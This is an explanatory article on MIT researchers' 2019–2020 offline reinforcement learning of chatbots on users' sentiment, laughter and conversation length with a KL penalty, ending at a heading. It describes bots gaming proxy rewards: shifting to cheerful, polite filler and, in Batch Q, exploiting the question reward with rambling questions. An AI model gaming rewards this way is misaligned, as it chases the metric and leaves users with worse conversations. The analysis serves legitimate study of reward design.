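# Training chatbots offline on users' sentiment, laughter and conversation length, with a KL penalty

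## What was attempted, and the terms needed to follow it

Offline training on user reactions uses records of past conversations to improve a chatbot. In 2019 and 2020 Natasha Jaques, Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with Shixiang Gu of Google Research, tried it on small neural chatbots built for casual talk on any subject. They rewarded the bots for replies that left users sounding pleased, laughing or writing at greater length, and for some features of the replies themselves, such as asking a question or avoiding repetition. To keep the bots' English plausible, they also penalised them for departing from the language model they started from. The language stayed mostly plausible, but the bots shifted toward cheerful and polite filler, and people rated them below the original model. The experiment is still relevant, although its chatbots are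 long obsolete, because a penalty of the same form is now common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers.

### Why imitation was not enough

Chatbots of this kind learned by imitation. Developers adjusted a neural network until it gave high probability to the replies in a large body of written dialogue, such as film scripts or forum threads. This teaches grammar and some sense of topic, but it is a poor way to teach what people enjoy, because almost any remark has many acceptable answers and the training text usually records only one.

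In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, a companion study by the same group, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) criticised the best generative chatbots of the day for wandering off topic, repeating themselves and misjudging emotional tone. One of their bots, trained on film dialogue, answers "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which looks fine on its own. In a live chat, the same bot answers "i'm feeling sad today" with "no" and then apologises over and over. The study also found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, was a weak guide to how people rated a bot after talking to it, and that the sentiment of the users' messages was a better one.

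The simplest remedy is to ask people. The group's chat page had upvote and downvote buttons beside every reply, and the researchers encouraged users to cast these deliberate, or manual, votes. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, report that users still voted too seldom to provide a good training signal. The group wanted to use implicit reactions instead. These are things users do anyway while chatting, such as laughing or writing more, that can be read as signs that they like a reply. Every message a user types can carry such a reaction, whereas most replies receive no vote.

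A bot could also learn directly from the public as it talks, but Microsoft's experimental chatbot Tay had already shown the risk. Microsoft put Tay online on 23 March 2016, and two days later its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Jaques and colleagues cite Tay as their reason for testing a bot before release, and again to explain why they cleaned their data.

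The researchers planned to separate conversation from training. Existing bots chat with people while a server logs everything. Afterwards, software scores how the users reacted, and a new bot trains on the scored log without talking to anyone. The researchers then test the new bot on a limited number of people. If it performs acceptably, they can put it online, where its conversations supply the next log. Because scoring happens after the conversations, they can also devise a new score later and train another bot on the same log. This arrangement alone doesn't prevent what went wrong with Tay, because a log contains whatever users typed, including abuse, which filtering has to deal with.

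### The platform and the two papers

The conversations came from neural.chat, a website the group built to collect them and whose code it published. Visitors typed messages to one of the bots and got immediate replies. The server could hold more than 30 bots in memory and handle hundreds of visitors at a time. The page displayed the sentiment a detector assigned to the user's messages, and after the chat it asked for ratings of quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales. Many of the visitors were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Because they were chatting as a job, their laughter and sentiment may differ from those of people who seek out a chatbot themselves.

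Two papers report the training experiments. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, a preprint from July 2019, is based on a log of 14,232 pairs, each consisting of one user message and one bot response. The 2020 paper by Jaques and colleagues appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. By then the log had grown to 46,061 pairs. The researchers removed one-character messages, profanity and invalid inputs, about 2 per cent of the total, and trained on the remaining 45,179.

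Both documents present the same method, Way Off-Policy (WOP), but the rewards changed between them, from seven in the preprint to a different set of eight in the 2020 paper. To choose the eight, the group computed 30 candidate scores and checked which were higher on replies that users had upvoted. Conversation length did not pass this check. The change in rewards, and a difference in the underlying chatbot described below, can affect comparisons between the two documents' figures.

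### A conversation as a reinforcement-learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a program starts in some state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program to choose actions that bring more reward. The state, action and reward are obvious in games, the textbook example, but in a chat someone has to define them.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues print a conversation from neural.chat in which the user mentions "working way too hard on this paper deadline". The bot replies "hey man, i'm sorry you're having a rough day!" and the user answers "it's okay, it'll get better soon."

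Before the reply begins, the state is the text of the conversation so far, ending with the remark about the deadline. The bot does not choose its reply whole. It chooses one token, roughly a word or a punctuation mark, from a vocabulary of 20,000, and that choice is the action. It picks "hey". The state is now the same text with "hey" on the end. It picks "man", and so on for around eleven tokens until the reply is complete. Then the user answers, and software turns the answer into a reward. This one contains no laughter, but a sentiment detector might well score it as mildly positive. (Some of the group's rewards look at the bot's reply instead, or compare it with what the user wrote.)

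Choosing eleven tokens from a vocabulary of 20,000 gives about 2 × 10^47 possible replies. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and a log of 45,179 pairs contains only a tiny fraction of the possible replies.

The bot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next token. For each state s, the policy assigns a probability, written π(a|s) in the papers, to every possible next token a. After "hey man, i'm", for example, a policy might give "sorry" a probability of 0.3 and "glad" a probability of 0.05. Training changes only these probabilities.

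To know which way to change them, the program needs an estimate of how well each token will turn out. This is the *Q-value*, the total future reward it can expect if it picks token a in state s and then carries on with its policy:

Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Jaques and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later adds 0.25 to the Q-value now. There are too many states to keep a table of Q-values, so a neural network estimates them. The group used Q-learning, a family of methods that trains the network until each estimate roughly equals the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

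In *online* learning, the program tries its current policy on users and adjusts to their responses. If it overvalues a phrase, it will use the phrase, get a poor response and lower its estimate. In *offline* reinforcement learning, which the preprint calls batch reinforcement learning, the program has only the log. Each entry records a state, the token chosen, the reward and the state that followed. If the program overvalues a phrase that no bot in the log used, it gets no user response to correct its estimate.

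The logged conversations also came from other chatbots. The group had trained more than 40, with different architectures and training texts, and Jaques and colleagues note that these used language quite differently from the policy they were now training. Learning from actions that another policy chose is called off-policy learning, and the "way" in Way Off-Policy presumably refers to how much the earlier bots differed from the new policy.

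### The prior, and how to measure distance from it

Because no users are present during training, the method keeps the new policy close to the *prior*, a frozen copy of the pretrained language model, which is already known to produce reasonable language. Later papers call the prior the reference model. Like the policy, it gives every next token a probability, p(a|s). The policy starts with the same weights as the prior, so the two are identical at first, and the method has to limit how far training moves the policy away.

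*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) puts a number on that. For a policy q and a prior p it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) × (ln q(x) − ln p(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that only two words can follow "i am so", "happy" and "tired", and that the prior gives each a probability of 0.5. Training then changes the policy's probabilities to 0.9 for "happy" and 0.1 for "tired". "Happy" contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.529, to the divergence, and "tired" contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or −0.161, for a total of 0.368 nats. The divergence would be zero if the policy still matched the prior.

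If the prior had instead given "happy" a probability of only 0.001, and training again took the policy to 0.9, the divergence would be 5.89 nats, sixteen times as much. A policy that *always* says "happy" where the prior was evenly split has a divergence of just 0.69 nats. Divergence is large when the policy favours words that were nearly impossible under the prior, but stays modest when the policy settles on one of several words that were already likely.

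The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping policy and prior in the first example gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. The WOP papers put the policy first, as above. The tokens' divergences add up over a whole reply, so ten choices like the first one would total about 3.7 nats. A *KL penalty* subtracts an amount proportional to this total from the quantity the policy is trained to maximise.

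### The chatbots

The bots were hierarchical recurrent networks, a type no longer used for general chat. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a running summary as a vector. The main model in the 2020 paper was the Variational Hierarchical Recurrent Encoder Decoder, or VHRED, from *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, 2016). It chains three such networks. An encoder compresses the words of the latest message into a vector. A context network, updated once per message, keeps track of the whole conversation. A decoder then writes the reply token by token. Before the decoder starts, the model draws a random vector from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean and spread depend on the conversation, so that the same remark can receive different replies. Training this part involves its own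 KL divergence and "prior", which are separate from the KL penalty and the prior defined above.

The choice of VHRED probably mattered less than the text it was trained on. In a sister paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) justify the choice by saying that the companion study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues had found VHRED the most effective of several related designs. But that study found no significant difference between the three designs it compared. It did find that bots trained on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat got significantly better ratings than bots trained on film scripts. The group started its reinforcement learning from a Reddit-trained model.

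They also found an advantage for VHRED-EI, a version with extra layers that learn to predict the emotion and meaning of each message. The difference in the underlying chatbot mentioned earlier is between plain VHRED and VHRED-EI. The 2020 paper puts plain VHRED in its main results and VHRED-EI in an appendix, and the ratings in the 2019 preprint match those in the appendix. Even VHRED-EI trained on Reddit, which had the highest quality rating in the companion study, averaged only 2.86 out of 7.

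All of these models were tiny by today's standards. VHRED has 76.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and VHRED-EI has 95.4 million. Replies were limited to 30 tokens, and the model used only the last five utterances, so it had at most about 150 tokens of conversation to work from. Pretraining took around six hours. The reinforcement learning took about half an hour per bot on a single GTX 1080, a gaming graphics card. Large present-day chatbots have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, thousands of times as many as VHRED, and can take in a book-length text at once.

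## Turning users' reactions into reward numbers

The neural.chat log contained text and a few votes, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each reply. Jaques and colleagues therefore wrote programs that score every reply in the finished conversations on several features. Each score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that training maximises in place of the developers' real goal, a good conversation. They describe knowing when a person is satisfied with a conversation as an unsolved problem and offer their scores as a first step.

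Ghandeharioun and colleagues print an exchange that shows how little evidence the programs have. A user asks a bot "do you love me?" and the bot answers "it's a bit personal, so I sent you a dm" (a private message). The user replies "i'm blushing". A human reader would probably count this as a success, but a program has to detect it from the user's two words or the wording of the bot's reply.

### Why not rely on votes

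Jaques and colleagues call signals such as sentiment "dense" because they occur much more often than votes. A later study of a different kind of chatbot, a coding assistant that Google provides to its own programmers, gives some idea of how much more often. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a sample of 372 developers, with about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns. The developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on about 0.6 per cent of turns, in about 2 per cent of conversations. The researchers also had a language model rate the sentiment of every developer message except the first in each conversation, which has no earlier answer to react to. They could score about 67 per cent of conversations this way, as the rest had only one developer message.

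Comparing 67 per cent with 2 per cent overstates the advantage, because most of the scored messages expressed no feeling. About 7 per cent of turns were scored negative and 1 per cent positive, so sentiment was informative on roughly 8 per cent of turns. That is still thirteen times the rate of button clicks, but nearly all of the gain comes from negative messages. Positive messages, which the chatbot group wanted its bots to elicit, were hardly more common than clicks. People making small talk presumably show more feeling than people fixing code, so these percentages may not apply to small talk.

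The extra signal is also less reliable than a click. Two of the researchers labelled 150 turns by hand, and the automatic rating agreed with them 75 per cent of the time, more often on negative turns (85 per cent) than on positive ones (69 per cent). An early version often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so the team added a step to separate the developer's own words from the error log. Nam and colleagues mainly propose using sentiment to find conversations worth a closer look. A mistake there wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but if the same score is used as a reward, the bot learns from the mistake.

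### Signals that come from the user

To measure sentiment, the chatbot group used DeepMoji, a neural network that had learned from a very large collection of tweets to predict the emojis in them. For any message, it gives a probability to each of 64 common emojis. The group assigned every emoji a weight, higher for happier ones, and added up the results:

sentiment = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₄p₆₄

Here p is an emoji's probability and w is its weight. As an invented example, suppose that for the message "i'm blushing", DeepMoji assigns a probability of 0.5 to a smiling face with weight 1, 0.2 to a crying face with weight −1, and the rest to emojis with weight 0. The message then scores 0.3, which is credited to the bot's reply about the private message.

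The group used sentiment because psychological research on listening links emotion to the sense of being understood. Their own data also gave some support for this choice. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the 100 best-rated conversations with the 100 worst and found that users sounded more positive in the best ones, and that many people left soon after writing something negative.

However, DeepMoji measures the mood of a message regardless of what caused it. If a user writes "my sister just had a baby!", the bot's preceding reply gets a high score even if it was a poor reply. The score is low when a user trusts the bot enough to describe a terrible week. Politeness also distorts the score. Most people answer "have a great day" with a phrase like "thanks, you too!", which sounds happy even if the conversation was unproductive.

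*Sentiment transition* was meant to reward improvement in the user's mood. In the training papers, it depends on whether the user's most positive message came later in the conversation than the most negative one. Because only the order matters, a slight recovery counts as much as a large one. The reward also favours a bot that annoys someone early and then makes up for it over a bot that is pleasant throughout but gets its warmest response at the start. The self-play study used the same name for the change in the user's sentiment from just before a bot reply to just after it.

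Laughter was simpler to score. Humour and conversation researchers have linked it to affiliation and solidarity, so the programs counted it in the user's reply. Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted "ha", and the training papers give "ha" and "lol" as examples of the strings counted. If each "ha" counts separately, "hahaha" scores three times as much as "lol".

The laugh count also depends on whether the program looks for whole words or for letters anywhere in the text. The letters "ha" occur in "what", "that", "chat" and "have", so a program that matched them everywhere would find two laughs in "what? that makes no sense". It is unclear from the papers which method the group used. Even a perfect laugh detector could not separate laughter at a chatbot's jokes from laughter at its blunders, because a "haha" looks the same in both cases.

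The number of words in the user's next message, which the group called *words elicited*, was meant to measure engagement. People did write more in the conversations they rated highly. But a short reply such as "i'm blushing" can be a good sign, and users may write more because they have to explain again what they meant. A bot can also get more words out of people by asking them to explain things.

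### How the length formula divides the credit

The remaining user signal was the length of the whole conversation. Jaques and colleagues took this idea from XiaoIce, a Microsoft companion chatbot whose developers tracked the number of turns per session. Conversation length has remained a popular measure. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) argues that a chatbot for casual talk exists to be engaging and entertaining, so average conversation length and user retention are better measures than the overlap between a bot's reply and a reference answer.

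An average over many conversations is enough to compare two bots. To train one, the group had to divide the credit for a long conversation among its replies. The papers give utterance n, in a conversation with N turns, a reward of

γ^(N−n) · N

for every n smaller than N. The symbol γ is the same one they use for the training discount, which they set to 0.5. The papers do not give a separate value for this formula, so the following arithmetic assumes that 0.5 applies here as well.

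The first utterance gets a reward of 0.5³ × 4 = 0.5 in a four-turn conversation, but 0.5⁹ × 10 ≈ 0.02 in a ten-turn conversation. The third utterance gets 2 if the conversation stops at turn four, and about 0.08 if it continues to turn ten. The reward was meant to encourage longer conversations, but an utterance gets less reward the longer the conversation continues after it.

The total increases with length, from 3.5 for the four-turn conversation to almost 10 for the ten-turn one. But nearly nine-tenths of the longer conversation's total goes to utterances seven, eight and nine. The early replies that kept the user interested get almost nothing, and the largest share goes to what the bot wrote just before the user left.

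Q-learning passes later rewards back to earlier choices, but it discounts them. Counting one step per utterance, the discounted total from the first utterance onward is 1.5 in the four-turn conversation and 0.18 in the ten-turn one, so the shorter conversation still scores higher. With γ at 0.99, the longer conversation would score higher, with a total of about 9.1 compared with 3.9. Whether the length reward discouraged the long conversations it was meant to encourage therefore depends on which value of γ the group's code used.

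It is also somewhat unclear what conversation length meant on this site. XiaoIce users can leave at any time, so staying is a choice. The group's paid workers had to complete a minimum number of turns before they could rate a bot, three in the self-play study and six in the later tests, and anyone paid by the task has a reason to stop there. When people use a chatbot to get something done, a long conversation can even be a bad sign. In the Google logs, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones.

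### Signals the bot can earn alone

The other signals concern the reply itself, so software can compute them as soon as the bot has written it.

One reward is for similarity between the user's message and the bot's reply. The group cites research in which people who match each other's language style are more likely to start relationships and stay in them, and research on paraphrasing as a listening skill. They also chose this reward because their bots had trouble staying on topic for even a few exchanges. To compare meanings, the software turns each message into a list of numbers called an embedding and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The self-play study did this with a model called Infersent, which uses 4,096 numbers per sentence, and the 2020 paper used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). The 2020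 paper also rewards plain word overlap. On either measure, a bot that repeats the user's message word for word gets the highest possible score.

The question reward gives 0.5 if the reply contains one of six question words (how, what, where, why, when, who) and another 0.5 if it contains a question mark. The justification is again that good listeners ask questions. Under this rule, "what?" scores 1, while "are you feeling any better?" scores 0.5, the same as "i know what you mean", which is not a question. The rule doesn't check whether a question fits the conversation or whether the user has already answered it.

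For the 2020 paper, the group added a reward for the bot's own sentiment, computed by running DeepMoji on the reply. A bot can increase this score by sounding cheerful, regardless of what the user just said.

They also added two rewards for low repetition, which earlier work had linked to better conversation. One counts repeated words within a single reply, and the other counts them over the whole conversation. They excluded very common words such as "the" from both counts and reversed the sign so that less repetition gives a higher reward. A bot therefore loses points for repeatedly mentioning a user's dog, even if the user wants to talk about it, but not for expressing the same sentiment again in different words. It can also give every user the same pleasantries without penalty, because the count covers one conversation at a time.

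### The two sets of weights

To train a bot on several signals at once, the group multiplied each score by a weight and added the results. The table below gives the weights from *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, rounded to three decimals, next to those from the 2020 paper. A dash means the signal was not in the combination.

| Signal | Depends on the user's reaction? | 2019 weight | 2020 weight |
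|---|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | Yes | 0.142 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment transition | Yes | 0.142 | – |
| User laughter | Yes | 0.153 | 0.10 |
| Words elicited | Yes | 0.148 | – |
| Conversation length | Yes | 0.120 | – |
| Similar meaning, user and bot | No | 0.138 | 0.15 |
| Word overlap, user and bot | No | – | 0.15 |
| Questions from the bot | No | 0.157 | 0.10 |
| Bot sentiment | No | – | 0.10 |
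| Low repetition within a reply | No | – | 0.15 |
| Low repetition across the conversation | No | – | 0.15 |

In the table, the signals that depend on the user's reaction add up to about 70 per cent of the weight in the 2019 paper and 20 per cent in the 2020 paper. Jaques and colleagues classify the rewards differently. They say the model can optimise four of the eight rewards itself, and they group the two similarity scores with the user signals because these scores involve the user's text. The table lists both scores as independent of the user's reaction because they compare the bot's reply with the message the user has already sent, which the bot can match without getting any particular response.

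The weights are only a rough guide to how much each signal mattered. A question score never exceeds 1, while a raw word count can easily reach 20, so equal weights would not give the two equal influence unless the software first put them on a common scale.

For the 2020 paper, the group tried only three sets of weights, starting with equal weights and then giving slightly more weight to repetition and similarity. They chatted with the resulting bots and chose the set whose bot behaved most as they wanted. The choice therefore reflects the researchers' own impressions, and three sets are too few to rule out a better one.

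### Checking the signals against votes

The group chose the eight signals more systematically. The 30 candidates also included the length of the bot's reply and a rating from a classifier for toxic language. The group compared the average of each score across upvoted, downvoted and neutral replies, looking for scores that rose with approval. Because the scores have different units, the group converted them to z-scores, which give the number of standard deviations a value is above or below the average.

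Votes are too rare to train on, but a few hundred can be enough to compare two averages, as here. Training on votes takes far more data because the chatbot has to learn which of countless possible replies would earn one.

The paper is inconsistent about which signals passed the test. Its appendix lists sentiment, laughter and the two repetition measures as the scores of the bot's own text that were associated with upvotes. But the list of weights includes questions instead of the bot's laughter, so it is unclear whether the question reward passed.

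Conversation length did not pass, possibly in part because of the formula. With γ at 0.5, an excellent third reply in a ten-turn conversation scores close to zero, so an upvote for it would count as evidence against length. In the self-play study, which used whole conversations, people talked longer in the conversations they rated highly.

Specificity also failed, because upvoted replies were no more specific than the others. The score is high for messages with rare words and low for those with only common ones, and the group considered using it to discourage what they call "vacuous phrases". They note that a bot with no store of facts can say little of substance, so there may have been few specific replies that were also good. Nothing in the final reward directly favoured substance over filler.

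The test also treats votes as the standard of quality, so it can reject signals that voters are indifferent to, but not signals that they like for a poor reason. Suppose that people tend to upvote warm replies even when they are empty. Cheerful replies will then have more upvotes, and bot sentiment will pass the test even if cheerfulness has no effect on the quality of the conversation or makes it worse.

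A vote also applies to a single reply. A user may upvote "i hope you have a great day" the first time but be tired of such remarks by the sixth. That boredom might appear only in the rating at the end of the chat, if at all.

Another problem is that signals from users can reflect their mood. A user in a good mood is likely to laugh more, write more cheerfully and upvote more generously, so laughter and votes would rise together even if the bot's reply had little to do with either.

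### What the self-play study adds

The group did have ratings of whole conversations, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues used to test a similar set of signals. They fitted a linear regression, which predicted people's quality ratings from a weighted sum of measures of sentiment, laughter, similarity, questions and words elicited. A program chose the weights that brought the sum as close as possible to the ratings.

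They then had each bot talk to itself for 100 conversations of ten turns each, feeding every reply back in as the next message. When fitting the weights used to score a bot, they left out all human conversations with that bot to keep the test fair. Each bot's average self-play score correlated with its human quality rating at r above 0.7 (1 is a perfect correlation) and with its empathy rating at above 0.8. Earlier automatic measures stayed below 0.5.

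This is good evidence that the signals carry some information about quality, but the estimate is imprecise because the main comparison covers only twelve bots. If each bot counts as one data point, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 is about 0.2 to 0.9. The result also applies to a regression fitted to people's ratings, which produced neither set of weights in the table.

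The correlation was also measured across whole bots, but a reward has to rank individual replies. Some of the twelve bots were trained on film scripts and others on Reddit, and people clearly preferred the Reddit ones. A score could separate those two groups well and still be poor at picking the better of two replies from the same bot.

The correlation cannot show how the signals behave once a bot is trained to increase them, because none of the twelve bots had been trained by reinforcement learning to score highly. Among such bots, asking questions might go along with following the conversation because both come from having learned on better dialogue. Once training rewards question words and question marks directly, a bot can raise its score by adding "what about you?" to every reply while following the conversation no better than before, so the relationship that made the score useful no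 longer holds.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that their combined score is harder to exploit than a single signal because its parts conflict with one another. They still advise against directly optimising it on self-play, where the bot writes both halves of the conversation. They suggest instead having the bot talk to a different model or a frozen copy of itself, or adding a second network that learns to tell real conversations from generated ones. A separate partner stops the bot from supplying its own laughter, but the bot can still raise scores such as the question reward through its own half of the conversation.

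## Why ordinary Q-learning breaks down on a fixed log

Once every reply in the log had a score, the group trained a bot with standard Q-learning, which they called Batch Q, as the main baseline for their own method. The bot wrote barely coherent English because of the way Q-learning estimates the value of words that nobody in the log used.

### The Bellman update

For each record in the log, training moves the network's estimate Q(s, a) toward a target:

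target = r + γ × max Q_T(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman update, where r is the logged reward, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum runs over every possible next token a′.

Q_T is the estimate from a second network, the target network, whose weights follow those of the main network. In the 2020 paper its update rate was 0.005, which normally means that it moves 0.5 per cent of the way toward the main network at each update, so it stays fairly steady while the main network changes. Both networks started with the weights of the pretrained language model, so at first they should have ranked words much as that model did, but training on rewards then overwrote that ranking.

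Only r in this formula comes from users. The rest is the network's own estimate for the next step, and any error in that estimate carries over into the new one.

### How the maximum turns noise into optimism

Suppose a bot has written "hey" and could continue with "man", "there", "friend" or "you", each with a true value of 1. The network, trained on little data, estimates these values at 0.7, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.9. The estimates are right on average, but the update uses the largest, 1.4. With a discount of 0.5 and no immediate reward, the target for "hey" is 0.7, when it should be 0.5.

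The error tends to be upward. An estimate that is too low is rarely picked as the maximum, so it does little harm, but one that is too high is often picked. The network then uses the inflated value of "hey" to calculate the value of whatever came before it.

Overestimation gets worse with more options. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of eight estimates will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations too high, and the largest of 20,000 about 4. Jaques and colleagues also compare a typical game, which has around eight actions, to their chatbot's vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. In a real network, the errors are not independent, because similar words share many weights, and the words' true values differ. The exact figures would therefore be different, but with a large vocabulary the highest estimate is still more likely to be far too high.

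### Why users would correct the error and a log does not

This optimism can be useful in online learning. Jaques and colleagues describe it as a built-in drive to explore, since it sends the bot toward the words it has the least data on. Once the bot has tried "hey there" on users, the estimate falls from 1.4 toward 1, and the bot moves on to whichever continuation now has the highest estimate.

Offline, the estimate for "hey there" stays at 1.4 or shifts as the network trains on other words, unless some bot in the log said it in a similar conversation. A badly wrong Q-value for a choice that the log hardly contains is called *extrapolation error*. It and overestimation reinforce each other, because the network produces a Q-value for every token, including those it has no evidence about, and the maximum operation then selects the highest.

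Even if all 45,179 logged replies had used the full 30 tokens, the log would contain fewer than 1.4 million token choices. A state includes the preceding conversation, so apart from a few common openings, most states occur only once. For a state that occurs once, the log records what happened after one token and has no data on the other 19,999. The next state s′ in a record did occur, but the token with the highest estimated value there is usually one that no bot tried, so even the value of a logged token depends on guesses about untried ones.

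Batch Q can fail even when it has only two actions to choose from instead of a large vocabulary. In an appendix, Jaques and colleagues test it on CartPole, a standard exercise where a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They first trained a program online and saved its experience, then trained other programs on the saved records alone, repeating each experiment 50 times. When the records came only from the fully trained program, Batch Q failed to learn. A skilled program rarely lets the pole tip far, so its records contain little about what happens after a bad push, and Batch Q had no way to learn that those pushes were bad.

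The variety of bots behind the neural.chat log therefore helps somewhat. More than 40 chatbots with different habits try more kinds of reply than one good chatbot would, though their replies are still far from covering the vocabulary.

### What Batch Q wrote

Jaques and colleagues print a short exchange with the Batch Q bot. The user opens with "hey, what's up?" and the bot responds "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting", then adds several more fragments. When the user agrees to talk, the bot asks "where did you say to me?", then says "you are so good for you" and starts to repeat it.

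According to the paper, this happens because the bot exploits the question reward, asking only questions and using the maximum number of tokens every time. The printed replies roughly fit that description. Both open with a question and run to about 29 tokens, counting punctuation, close to the limit of 30. The first breaks off mid-phrase. But the replies also include "that sounds so exciting" and "you are so good for you", which are not questions, so the bot was not only asking questions.

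Errors in the Q-values are a likelier cause of the rambling, which the question reward cannot explain. One question word and one question mark already earn that reward's maximum of 1, so the bot gains nothing from it by asking a second question or continuing to the limit. If this bot trained on the eight rewards in the 2020 paper, it also lost points for repeating "want" and "good", since low repetition had 30 per cent of the total weight. With accurate Q-values, the bot could have asked one sensible question and stopped. But if the network overestimates the value of some continuation at every step, the token that ends the reply will never have the highest Q-value.

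A bot that asks too many questions because the reward favors them has learned the reward correctly, so the reward needs to change. A better reward would do little for a bot that writes "where did you say to me?" because it has overestimated the value of the phrase. That bot needs better value estimates.

The researchers also measured how far each policy moved from the pretrained language model during training. Batch Q moved away quickly and kept going, steadily losing what it had learned about ordinary English. The researchers could not detect this from its Q-values, because a badly overrated phrase has a high Q-value, just as a good one does. They chose when to stop training by chatting with each bot at three different points and keeping the best version, so the procedure still included a little human interaction, though only with the researchers themselves.

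### Taking the lowest of five estimates

One remedy is to lower the network's value estimates for words where those estimates are uncertain. The group measured this uncertainty using *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, a fifth of them in the underlying VHRED model. Developers normally use dropout during training to stop a network from relying too heavily on any one unit. If they leave it on and run the same input through the network several times, its outputs vary, and earlier research had shown that the spread can approximately measure uncertainty.

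The group ran the target network five times for each next state, switching off a different random set of units each time. For each token, they kept the lowest of the five estimates. The Bellman update then took the maximum of these lowest values.

Suppose the log contains many replies in which "man" follows "hey", and the five passes give "man" values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. "Banana" almost never follows "hey", and its five values are −0.4, 0.3, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.0. Both words average 1.0. An ordinary update that relied on a single pass might use the 2.0 for "banana". The pessimistic update compares the lowest value for each word, 0.9 and −0.4, and uses the 0.9 for "man".

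Taking the minimum of five passes reduces the optimism without removing it. If the errors are again independent and follow a bell curve, now across passes as well as words, the largest of 20,000 single estimates is about 4 standard deviations too high. The largest of 20,000 five-pass minimums is still about 1.2 standard deviations too high, because with so many words, a few will get high estimates in all five passes. The minimum also doesn't help with errors that all five passes share. The passes use the same weights, so a network that has learned to overestimate a phrase may do so in every pass.

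Jaques and colleagues write that the change improved fluency a little, but their table shows it falling from 2.85 to 2.15 out of 7 for the main chatbot. Only the appendix shows a small rise, from 2.36 to 2.46, for the enhanced chatbot VHRED-EI.

### Letting the language model propose the words

Another approach is to stop the bot from considering strange words. Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Scott Fujimoto and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a second model to imitate the actions in the log, uses it to propose a few candidates in each state, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. Because the candidates resemble logged actions, their Q-values should be reasonably accurate.

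The chatbot group adapted this into a discrete version, DBCQ, as a stronger baseline than Batch Q. To choose each token, DBCQ samples several candidates from the prior and picks the one the Q-network scores highest. With only one candidate, the bot would write exactly like the prior, and with a very large number it would come close to Batch Q. The group also gave DBCQ the five-pass minimum described above to make the comparison fairer.

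DBCQ produced nearly random text, although it should have written better English than Batch Q. The paper's explanation is that the prior affects which words DBCQ considers but does not directly influence the Q-network that chooses among them. As Q-learning proceeds, the network moves away from the prior, its estimates for the words the prior suggests become unrealistic, and it picks the wrong ones.

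As a rough illustration, suppose that 5 per cent of the prior's probability goes to words that don't fit, and that the bot draws ten candidates for each token. About 40 per cent of the time, at least one candidate will be a word that doesn't fit. If the Q-network overrates such words, the bot will write one at about 40 per cent of its steps, compared with 5 per cent if it took a single word from the prior. Nearly every eleven-token reply will then contain an error. After the first error, the prior will be continuing a sentence that already makes no sense, so its next candidates will probably be worse.

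Jaques and colleagues left out the original BCQ's perturbation model, which makes small adjustments to each candidate action. Such adjustments work for continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, but not for words. They concede that the perturbation model may be critical to good performance. Fujimoto approved the adapted algorithm, according to their acknowledgements, but its failure is still weak evidence against the original.

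The missing perturbation model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CartPole also has discrete actions and DBCQ did at least as well there as Batch Q and plain imitation in every condition. Its performance dropped when the records came from a program that often acted at random, because the model proposing the actions had learned to imitate those random actions too.

Another difference between the two experiments may matter more. In CartPole, as in the original BCQ, the model that proposed actions was trained on the same records as the Q-network. For the chatbot, the group used the pretrained language model instead, because a model trained only on the small log would have learned far less English. This prior could propose plausible words that no logged bot had used in that conversation. The log might contain no evidence of those words' value, so the Q-network still had to extrapolate.

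Offline training can also avoid estimating the value of untried words. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) treats offline reinforcement learning for large language models as a form of fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate logged conversations, as in ordinary supervised training, but those with higher rewards get more weight. This training needs no maximum over possible next words. However, the model mostly learns to repeat the best of what is already in the log, whereas Q-learning can in principle combine a good opening from one conversation with a good continuation from another. The chatbot group kept Q-learning and relied on the KL penalty instead.

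### How far ahead a discount of 0.5 looks

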